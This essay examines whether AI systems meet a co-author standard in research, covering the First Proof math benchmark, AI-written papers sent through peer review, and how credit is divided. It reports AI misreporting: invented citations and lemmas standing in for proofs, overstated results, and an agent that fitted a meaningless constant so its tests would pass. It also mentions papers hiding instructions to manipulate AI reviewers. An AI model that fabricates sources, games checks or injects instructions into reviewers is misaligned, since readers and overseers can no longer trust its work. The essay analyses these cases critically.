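Problem 10 is the clearest comparison with a student. The task was to show that a von Neumann algebra (an infinite-dimensional system of operators) built from smaller ones according to a graph has a property called proper proximality. One of the contributors had already proved the analogous statement for groups, which are simpler objects. A student would have to adapt that proof to von Neumann algebras, which is difficult because arguments about groups do not always carry over.

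No system succeeded. ProofCouncil had the right approach, but one referee thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair the write-up. ChatGPT's strategy was also coherent, but it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply that paper. The UCLA harness did not answer the question. Momus invented a definition of proper proximality and attributed it to a paper older than the general concept. By this measure, the best public systems in June 2026 fell short of a strong third-year student in one narrow field.

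Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University and not the physicist who worked with Claude. You can make a Möbius band by twisting a strip of paper once and joining the ends, but only if the strip is long enough for its width. In a paper published in 2025, Schwartz proved that the length must be more than √3 times the width. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it, with breaks, for about four. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that may stretch or shrink in certain ways. His theorem does not apply to these, so a solver would have to find a new proof or see that the old one was relevant and adapt it.

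Three systems translated it, which is what Schwartz expected of a good graduate student, or a stellar undergraduate, who knew his earlier work. He had written that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own, but nobody submitted one for the main part of the problem. In the second half, ProofCouncil surprised the referees with a construction made of six triangles.

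Across the batch, the time a problem takes humans was a poor predictor of the referees' verdicts. Two systems gave flawless answers to a problem that had occupied two mathematicians for months, while all four failed on one that a student might finish in three weeks. According to 王, Williams, one of the organisers, suggests that the unsolved problems are not necessarily harder, but that their proofs are further from anything published. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team found that the systems failed either because they missed a single clever idea or because they had the right plan but could not complete the details.

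The months spent on Problem 6 also overstate what the AI systems did. The two mathematicians were working on a larger conjecture, over a summer in 2020 and again in 2023, and had to discover which statement about lattices would help. The systems received that statement and only had to prove it. A student given the same statement might have needed much less than four months.

### Uncredited arguments and missing steps

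All three passing solutions to Problem 2 relied on Schwartz's paper without proper credit. ProofCouncil's followed it line by line in places, even using its invented terms and diagram labels, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, whose identity the organisers say is easy to guess, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. ChatGPT cited him, but only as background for the other half of the proof.

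Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism. All three solutions still passed, because the organisers had told referees to give any correct and comprehensible proof minor revisions or better, however bad its citations or writing. The UCLA answer to Problem 7 also passed under this rule because its arguments were correct, though the referees agreed it was not fit to publish.

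So a pass in the second batch does not quite mean "publishable". *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), an announcement from Harvard CMSA, which hosted the referees, describes the second grade as "publishable with minor revisions". That description fits a proof with a small slip, but not ProofCouncil's treatment of Schwartz, which the organisers say a journal would probably reject on sight.

Invented citations are more serious than missing ones because they can take the place of a proof. For Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and it does not appear in Guth's paper. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both based their answers to Problem 3 on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. Even a slightly weaker version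 of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle an open conjecture.

The prompt may have made ChatGPT less candid by telling it to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves a system no honest way to finish if it gets stuck. Other systems were more candid. For example, ProofCouncil clearly stated that its answer to Problem 4 was incomplete, and the referees found that it had made real progress.

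Referees also kept finding that the solutions gave too much detail on routine steps and too little on the hard one, as Tao has found. One answer to Problem 9 explains that (*d* − 1) − *b* equals *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 has pages of easy material but only a vague paragraph about standard arguments at the crucial step.

These gaps can be very hard to see. In Problem 5, ChatGPT misquoted a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that exceptions are allowed but have probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake, and an adviser from a neighbouring field might well have missed it. A test that relied on the user's judgement would then have recorded a pass.

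### The third batch

The current results date from 14 October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) sets out a similar procedure, with proofs of up to 12 pages and about 30 referees. Instead of a single grade, the referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (whether a reader can follow the proof) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work). A plagiarised but valid proof can therefore score well for correctness and badly for attribution.

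The new scoring also penalises wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that correctness is scored from −1 to 1, a blank answer scores 0, and an average of 0.5 or more counts as correct. If a system's answers are always either perfect or worthless, submitting one raises its expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

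| System | Built on | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | A single prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, less than a third of what ChatGPT cost in June, when it passed five problems. ProofCouncil cost $1,888. It solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved, so together they solved all ten. The organisers say that both improved by two problems since June. That is correct for OpenAI's models, but ProofCouncil had only six graded passes in June, so it improved by three, or by two if the problem it lost to the server errors counts as a pass.

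MerLean did worse than the model it was partly built on. A harness adds another designer's decisions to the model's abilities, and those decisions can be bad. Siege, an Anthropic workflow, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Declining to answer kept its average score up, but a count of correct answers doesn't distinguish a blank from an error.

Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its submissions cost about $2,000 and all contained major errors. The referees found Humanize generally less capable than the best model of December 2025. A claim that AI meets the co-author standard in mathematics therefore applies, for now, only to a few commercial systems.

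The systems improved less at writing than at proving. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. Because the problems were new and the proofs could be longer, the rise in correct answers is an imperfect measure of progress, but easier questions are unlikely to explain all of it.

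First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had systems in this batch. It says it uses no money from AI companies to pay the editorial board. It also publishes the referee reports, so outsiders can check the verdicts. It plans a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027, with open-weight systems in a separate test.

A UCLA group that includes Tao has since tried both batches with a new harness, Ansatz, using an AI as the referee. On the third batch, a verifier built on GPT-6 Astra accepted Ansatz's proofs of nine problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. No expert has graded those proofs. Jiang and colleagues give some reason for caution about AI referees. When the agents that proposed each step also reviewed it, they rejected 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh AI verifier then checked 206 of the accepted steps, which were not chosen at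 random, and rejected 20. A second AI catches mistakes that the first accepts, but it may also make some of the same mistakes, as happened in the C-parameter project.

### Is a lemma enough for authorship?

First Proof tests only proofs. Its organisers say that finding interesting conjectures, and the right definitions and frameworks for approaching them, is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it.

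Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed Problem 7, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of a certain geometric object, and that its properties are fairly easy to deduce once someone understands what it is. He and his colleagues spent an hour proving one property and two or three more hours trying to prove a stronger one, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, but the question gave them the definition, so it didn't test the original part of the work.

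The systems also worked on questions that somebody had already answered in a few pages. A researcher who needs a lemma does not know whether it is true, let alone whether the proof is short. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 problems from Paul Erdős's collection that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the others scored nothing. Those problems are famous and hard, and the answers had to be in Lean, so the gap between 3% and the 70% on First Proof has several causes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an unreleased OpenAI model did better on a different set in October, with full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. That is still far below the public model's score on First Proof.

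Mathematicians make people authors for a single lemma if the paper needs it and not every specialist could have supplied it. By that custom, the passes in the second batch would earn different amounts of credit. A student who had found ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 would very likely be a co-author of the paper that the three contributors are preparing, and so would one who had proved the statement about lattices in Problem 6. The counterexample in Problem 7 took its discoverers an afternoon, and someone who had supplied it by email might get a line of thanks. The translated proof in Problem 2 might have made a short paper for a student who credited Schwartz, but a student who copied his labels and left out his name would have been reprimanded.

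The grades can also understate a system's contribution. ProofCouncil failed Problem 10, although its approach was correct and an expert could have finished the proof in a week or less. Joint papers often go through such a stage. If a student brought that draft to an adviser who repaired it, both names would normally go on the paper. First Proof requires a system to finish alone, which makes the result easy to interpret but excludes the collaboration that co-authorship involves.

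The organisers could narrow the gap with little extra work. After the referees have finished, each contributor could read the anonymous solutions to their own problem and say whether a student who had brought them that full or partial proof would have been made a coauthor. The contributors already know what each lemma does in its original paper and have estimated how long a person would take to prove it.

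## AI-written papers in ordinary peer review

First Proof gave its systems their questions and told its referees what counted as a pass. Most researchers have to find their own questions, and their papers go to whatever referees a journal or conference can get. Several groups have now sent AI-written papers through this ordinary process. This process tests much more of a researcher's job than a set of proofs does, but the verdict depends a good deal on luck.

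### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-documented trial used the AI Scientist, a harness built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with researchers at the universities of British Columbia and Oxford. It does machine learning research, where nearly all experiments take place on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

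1. Ideas. People supply a broad topic. The system proposes hypotheses, each with a plan for testing it, then searches a database of papers and discards any idea too close to existing work.
2. Experiments. The system writes code, runs it and plots the results. It keeps its attempts in a branching tree, repairing some of the versions that crash and building new variations on the most promising ones that work. It first gets a basic version running, then tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally removes components to see what each contributed.
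3. Writing. The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite over 20 rounds.
4. Review. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into one verdict.

Lu and colleagues thought the fairest test might be an "AI scientist Turing test", in which the system's papers go to the same blind referees as everyone else's. They chose a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and are easier to get into; this one accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

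With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the 43 papers under review. The referees knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the team's papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

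Lu and colleagues report that the organisers would very likely have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes, however, that the organisers skipped their own final review because the paper was withdrawn, and could in theory have rejected it.

### Who chose the three papers

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the selection. The system first produced about 20 ideas. The team then changed the prompt to encourage practical applications, in areas such as finance and public health, and got about 20 more. People picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code or the text.

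Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. Advisers do make that decision, but they rarely choose between several finished papers on the same idea. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering affected only the cost, because the same papers would have existed without it. That is true, but without it the referees would also have received the papers the team discarded, so selecting among outputs is a form of steering even when every run is autonomous.

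Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours, and that Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, put the cost at around $140. That is the cost per manuscript, not per accepted paper. If the team made five runs per idea, for example, its 15 manuscripts would have cost about $2,100.

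*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the system's first version, found that a manuscript required 3.5 hours of human work, mostly an undergraduate's, in addition to about $6 in computing. This is still very little for a paper. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a graduate student might need a whole semester to write a first workshop paper.

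Schneider also said that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70%. The acceptance rate supports her claim. If each of three papers had a 70% chance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time, so the AI Scientist's result was below average but not unusually bad. Three papers are also too few to estimate the system's long-run success rate with any precision, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the system could get at least one paper accepted, not how often it would.

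### What the referees did not catch

The successful paper tested a method for helping a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways. The method penalised the network for abrupt changes in how it represented its input from one step to the next. The penalty made little difference, and sometimes made training worse. The workshop was looking for interesting negative results, so it suited a system whose ideas often don't work.

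When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. This could undermine the results, because a network can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. One of the paper's figures also contradicted one of its conclusions, and the paper cited a 2016 textbook as the source of a well-known type of network that two other researchers had introduced in 1997.

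The referees asked for a better explanation of why the method should work and for tests on more kinds of networks and tasks. These requests were sensible, but a referee could make them without opening the code. One of the referees who recommended acceptance chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. Sakana's own researchers thought this paper was good enough for the workshop but none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

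### Two committees, the same papers

Human authors face unreliable referees too, and machine learning researchers have measured how unreliable they are. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading conference in the field, had two separate committees judge the same papers. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) gives the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
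|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was about what to reject. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 accepted only 22 of those. Still, the committees would have disagreed on about 39% if they had each chosen the same numbers of papers at random, so refereeing was better than random selection.

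NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 on a tenth of its submissions, when the conference was about five times bigger than in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. As in the first experiment, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process.

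Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and attributed half of the variation in referees' scores to subjective opinion. Over the next seven years, higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. This suggests that referees are better at sorting weak papers from decent ones than at ranking the good ones, though citations are a rough measure of quality.

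This noise affects any test based on acceptance, and any AI trained or tuned to imitate the referees. Lu and colleagues report that their automated reviewer is about as good as a human one. On papers too recent to be in its model's training data, it predicted a conference's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 50%. One NeurIPS committee predicted the other's decisions equally well, so the automated reviewer has matched people at a task they don't do very consistently.

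### Submitting until something gets in

Luck matters more when someone can submit many papers. Suppose referees accept a weak paper with probability *q*, and each decision is independent of the others. They reject all of *n* such papers with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of getting at least one accepted is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The 2014 experiment gives a rough value for *q*. Committee 2 accepted 22 of the 123 papers that committee 1 had rejected, or 18%. Some of those papers were good ones that had been unlucky the first time, so a weak paper would do worse at NeurIPS. It would probably do better at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

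| Chance for each paper (*q*) | 3 papers | 10 papers | 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% |
| 18% | 45% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sakana submitted three papers. If each had an 18% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would have been 45%. At 21% each, it would have been about even. So a system whose papers were well below the workshop's usual standard could easily have had one accepted.

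The quality of the individual papers hardly affects whether a large batch yields an acceptance. A hundred papers with a 5% chance each are almost certain to yield at least one, and would cost $14,000 at $140 apiece. On average, the first acceptance would come with the twentieth paper, at a total cost of $2,800. The chances are somewhat lower in practice, because papers from one system tend to share the same faults, so referees who reject one will often reject the next.

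In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some submissions, and it accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. NeurIPS reports that it accepted 92 extra papers because of this rule, which gave papers a second chance without any revision.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to blind review as a test of AI. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. In the paper's two shadow evaluations, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original studies gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

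The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. The AI Scientist's paper also got past its referees with a negative result from artificial data. The graders in the shadow evaluations may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they were much more likely than a typical referee to notice that the agents had barely answered them.

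### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, collected a much larger sample. Its organisers, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, required an AI to be the main author of every paper, contrary to the usual rules. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI models reviewed the other 253, human experts then looked at the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48.

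The human co-authors had to estimate how much of the work the AI had done on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. In 57% of submissions, they credited the AI with more than half of the work at every stage. In 23%, they credited it with at least 95% at every stage, but only 15% of accepted papers were in that group. That works out to an acceptance rate of about 12% for the group, compared with about 21% for the other submissions. People tended to contribute more to the hypothesis and experimental design than to the analysis and writing.

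This difference suggests that human help improved the papers. However, the estimates come from the co-authors themselves, and people who put more work into a project may also have chosen better projects. Some co-authors complained that the AI exaggerated its results or needed help to get beyond routine ideas. An automated check found at least one suspicious reference in 56% of the submissions.

At Agents4Science, a paper needed good marks from AI reviewers before any human expert saw it, so this was not a test by ordinary referees. The AI reviewers disagreed widely, with GPT-5 giving an average of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 4.2. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only the experiments that worked. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the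 organisers rejected both.

A smaller conference that year, ICAIS 2025, also used three AI reviewers but left each final decision to a human expert. According to *AiraXiv* (2026), it received 114 submissions, of which 82 were AI-generated and the rest human-written, and accepted 42 in total.

### Evidence from outside computing

Most of this evidence comes from computing. *Science or Slop?* (2026) classified 247 of the Agents4Science submissions and put 178 of them in computer and data sciences. The others included papers in biology, medicine, physics and finance.

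Two of the conference's three best papers were about economic or social questions. One simulated a job market with AI models as the participants, and the other studied whether lower towing fees led more people to reclaim their vehicles (Agents4Science, 2025). An economics professor who refereed the job market paper found it "really interesting" and its results well supported. In biology, the conference accepted a paper on a method for detecting when a simplified simulation of biochemical reactions breaks the second law of thermodynamics.

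None of these three projects needed a laboratory. They suggest that AI can do publishable computer-based work in several fields, but they appeared at a conference set up for AI papers, which is weak evidence of how they would have fared at an economics or biology journal.

### Papers with more human help

Sakana's next system, The Agentic Scientist, contributed to a paper that the artificial life conference ALIFE accepted as a main conference talk in 2026. The paper is about error diffusion, an old method of training a neural network by broadcasting one error signal to the whole network instead of calculating a separate correction for each connection. The method had previously worked only for choosing between two categories. The system extended it to many and reached 96.7% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits.

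*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the human contribution in unusual detail. People chose the research direction and the benchmarks, and wrote rules that a valid solution had to follow, including one that stopped the system from secretly using the standard training method. They also moved the work from image recognition to a second kind of task, checked the code and references, and revised the text.

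Before submission, the researchers added text equal to 17.5% of the system's draft and deleted 10.7% of the draft. Some of these edits were short but important. They corrected a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one on some tasks, when the evidence showed only that the two were about equal. They also removed citations that didn't support the text and added the original work on error diffusion.

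One referee recommended strong acceptance, one weak acceptance and one weak rejection. The researchers submitted only this paper, so by the selection formula alone, its acceptance is more impressive than one success out of three. But the referees judged the corrected version, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the system's draft. A student who had done the system's share of the work would almost certainly have been an author.

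Another system, Zochi, reached a higher-ranked venue. Its developer, Intology, reported in 2025 that the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a Zochi paper for the main proceedings of its annual meeting. According to Scientific American, people checked the results before submission and answered the referees. Those answers can determine whether a paper is accepted, and a junior author would normally help with them.

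In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) invented a researcher called Rachel So and published more than ten AI-generated papers under her name between March and October 2025, mostly on AI in academic publishing. Journals and preprint servers would not have allowed this, so the three researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server without peer review, and Google Scholar indexed them. Each paper disclosed that So was an AI.

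A bachelor's thesis cited one of the papers, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a submission, apparently without realising that she was an AI. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation. Neither event shows that the papers were good, because a student can cite a paper, and an editor can invite its author to review, after merely finding it in a search. Counting an AI's publications and citations would measure something even easier to obtain than a referee's approval.

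### A published paper that may be wrong

The physicist Steve Hsu published an article in *Physics Letters B* that he said was based on an original idea from GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, argued that the article was wrong. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit describes the dispute in his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* and quotes Oppenheim's warning that AI will produce papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

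Woit reports that Oppenheim judged the paper to be nonsense. A commenter named Sabine thought this word was too harsh and said it was not what Oppenheim had meant. Another commenter defended the word, saying the paper claimed to show one thing but used criteria for something else. Woit's post does not include a reply from Hsu, so it gives only one side of the argument.

If Oppenheim is right, GPT-5 supplied the central idea of a paper that passed peer review and was wrong. GPT-5 would still meet the co-author standard. A student who had the main idea would have been an author, and the paper was publishable in the sense that a journal published it. People also publish wrong papers, and they remain the authors after a refutation. But everyone who was supposed to catch the error, including Hsu, would have missed it.

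The referees may not have known that the idea came from an AI. One of Woit's readers complained that Hsu explained GPT-5's role in a separate paper and mentioned only minor AI assistance in the main one. If the referees didn't know, the review was an accidental blind test, and it showed that an AI's idea could convince expert referees. The idea's merit was still in dispute after publication.

### More papers than referees can read

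In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a cap that its statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. A cap of this kind prevents bulk submissions by one person, but the total can still grow if many people each submit one more paper than they used to.

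arXiv's moderators don't referee papers. Journals, which do, are also getting more of them. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, cite a 42% rise in submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* after ChatGPT's release. In economics, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly half of the papers on arXiv now contain at least one passage that a detector classifies as AI-written, up from almost none in 2022.

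Some referees are coping by using AI themselves. A detector classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, an AI-written paper sent to that conference had a fair chance of getting at least one AI-generated review. So a tester can no longer assume that a paper judged publishable has convinced human experts.

Bichler and Gopal distinguish technical soundness from significance, both of which journal acceptance has traditionally certified. They cite a 12-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance.

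The experiment also tested referees who could see only a paper's text. They flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 drafts whose flaws had been corrected. On numbers this small, that is barely better than flagging papers at random.

The value of an acceptance also depends on what else the journal receives. Bichler and Gopal define a journal's credibility as the share of genuine contributions among the papers it endorses. If a journal accepts 50% of sound papers and 5% of weak ones, and receives 100 of each, it publishes 50 sound papers and 5 weak ones, so 91% of what it publishes is sound. If AI makes papers easier to generate and the number of weak submissions rises to 1,000, the journal publishes 50 of each. An acceptance is then much weaker evidence that a paper is sound, even though the referees are as careful as before.

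In their mathematical model, this can reinforce itself. As readers come to trust the journal less, researchers with good papers have less reason to submit to it, and beyond a certain point its credibility collapses suddenly. The model also shows how rewarding good presentation can become harmful as it takes less effort to produce, even if the referees don't change their habits. They cite an experiment in which economists gave higher ratings to papers after language editing. Editing can make a contribution easier to understand, so this doesn't prove that the economists were misled by polished writing. But good writing is no longer modest evidence of a careful author, as it once was.

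A single acceptance has therefore lost most of its value as evidence that an AI meets the co-author standard. An acceptance rate is still informative if the tester decides in advance how many papers to submit, reports all the results (as First Proof does), and compares the rate with that of human papers at the same venue. Testers could also ask referees to score soundness and significance separately, so that a correct but trivial paper doesn't count the same as an important one.

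Measuring an AI system's acceptance rate would take a lot of referees' time. If a venue usually accepts 30% of papers and the system's true rate is 20%, a tester would need about 150 submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three reviews per paper, that is 450 reviews. Conferences are unlikely to welcome that, and the main ICLR conference does not allow purely AI-written papers.

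## Separating the AI's share from the human's

Anyone applying the co-author standard has to judge the finished paper, as referees do, and also know which parts the AI supplied. The AI's share is hard to tell from the paper itself, because researchers rewrite the text until it reads as a single argument, leave out most of what failed, and write "we" regardless of who did the work.

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, a physics paper from February 2026, is more open than most about the AI's contribution, but one passage still obscures it. In the introduction, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) state that GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, first conjectured their key formula. A few paragraphs later, they write that the small cases they worked out motivate "a guess for the all-n formula, which we verify directly". Someone who read only the second passage would assume that a physicist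 had made the guess.

The author list doesn't clarify the AI's share either. It names four physicists and "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI"; Weil is a vice president at the company. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett point out in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that no AI is on the list, although some people hailed this as the first paper with an AI author.

Many researchers don't disclose their use of AI. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, cites an analysis of 950,000 papers. It estimated that 9% to 16% involved AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it.

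A tester therefore has to look at how the work was done, including all the human steering and any earlier work the AI built on.

### Choosing the problem

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict how gluons scatter, physicists calculate an amplitude, which gives the probability of each outcome. Every gluon has one of two spin orientations, called plus and minus. According to a standard textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon is minus.

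Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected there were exceptions. The textbook argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, which is possible in a mathematical variant of spacetime with two time dimensions. The physicists worked out the amplitudes there by hand, but the expressions quickly became unwieldy, with two terms for four gluons, eight for five and 32 for six. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that they tried ChatGPT on the problem the previous spring, but "it just fumbled".

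Alexandru Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's who had joined OpenAI, then invited him to try the company's newest models on a hard problem. The table combines the Gazette's account with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026).

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Suspecting that the amplitude is not always zero | The physicists |
| Calculating the cases up to six gluons | The physicists, by hand |
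| Simplifying those cases | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Guessing a formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Proving the formula | An internal OpenAI model, in about 12 hours |
| Checking the proof and writing the paper | The physicists, in about a week |

A student who had done the models' three steps would have been an author, so the AI's work meets the co-author standard. The AI's share of the discovery is harder to determine. Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) argues that the main result is that the amplitude isn't zero, which would have been interesting even without the simple formula. It traces that insight to the physicists and to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Lupsasca works for OpenAI and Anthropic competes with it, so both had a reason to favor the view they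 took. Anthropic's description fits the table better.

Strominger had carefully chosen a problem that his group had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study who had been curious about these processes for about 15 years, told OpenAI that the example seemed "especially well-suited" to AI tools. He had long suspected that computers could automate the search for simple formulas. The result is therefore good evidence of how AI performs on problems where experts already have a complicated answer and want a simpler one, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on physics problems in general.

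The simple formula holds only in a special region, where one minus gluon decays into plus gluons and the amplitude, with some standard factors removed, is always 1, −1 or 0. OpenAI doesn't say in its account who decided to look there, so that choice is hard to credit to either the physicists or the AI. If a physicist made it, it was a valuable hint, because patterns often become visible once someone finds the right special case.

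### Hints and corrections

A hint of only a few words can contribute much of a solution. When OpenAI tried First Proof's first batch of problems, its prompt for one of them included the advice "Try using a BSS barrier type argument", which names a specific technique. Anthropic notes that this narrows the search considerably. An adviser who gave a student the same hint could reasonably claim part of the credit for the proof.

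*Physics Is All You Need?* shows how the strength of a hint matters. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a physicist, supervised an AI agent over 57 sessions in 12 working days as it wrote a program to predict how galaxies cluster. An established program did the same calculation, so the agent could test the new program's output against known answers.

The agent was stuck for 33 sessions. Its predictions for one group of quantities were off by 8% to 86%, and every adjustment that improved one made another worse. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and the motion of matter blurs it. The agent's program assumed this blurring was the same in every direction, but it is different along the line of sight.

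Nguyen first suggested that the program's whole design might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider it. The agent defended its design and kept adjusting numbers. Nguyen then supplied the missing physics, that the blurring depends on direction, and proposed a new design. The agent implemented it in one session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%.

The agent had surveyed the established program early on and knew that it contained a version with direction-dependent blurring, but it chose the simpler version and did not revisit the choice. Nguyen didn't test whether pointing to the direction-dependent version, without explaining the physics, would have been enough. If a tester writes only "one hint given", readers can't tell that the agent failed with a hint any attentive adviser could give and succeeded with one that needed a cosmologist.

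Two quantities were still slightly off, so the agent searched for a number that would correct them, and found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%. The program passed all its tests. Nguyen asked what 0.27 meant in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it meant nothing. Nguyen then guided the agent to replace it with three lines of correct physics, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced it. Nothing in those lines shows that a person had to ask for them.

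### Improving the AI's proof

People can also change a result after the AI has finished. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproved two conjectures that theoretical computer scientists had used for years to argue that other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

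The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take a number of steps that grows like *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and the conjecture was that nobody could lower the exponent. The new exponent is 1.9992. The other conjecture was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The result is important because it shows that the exponent can be lowered at all, even though the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors.

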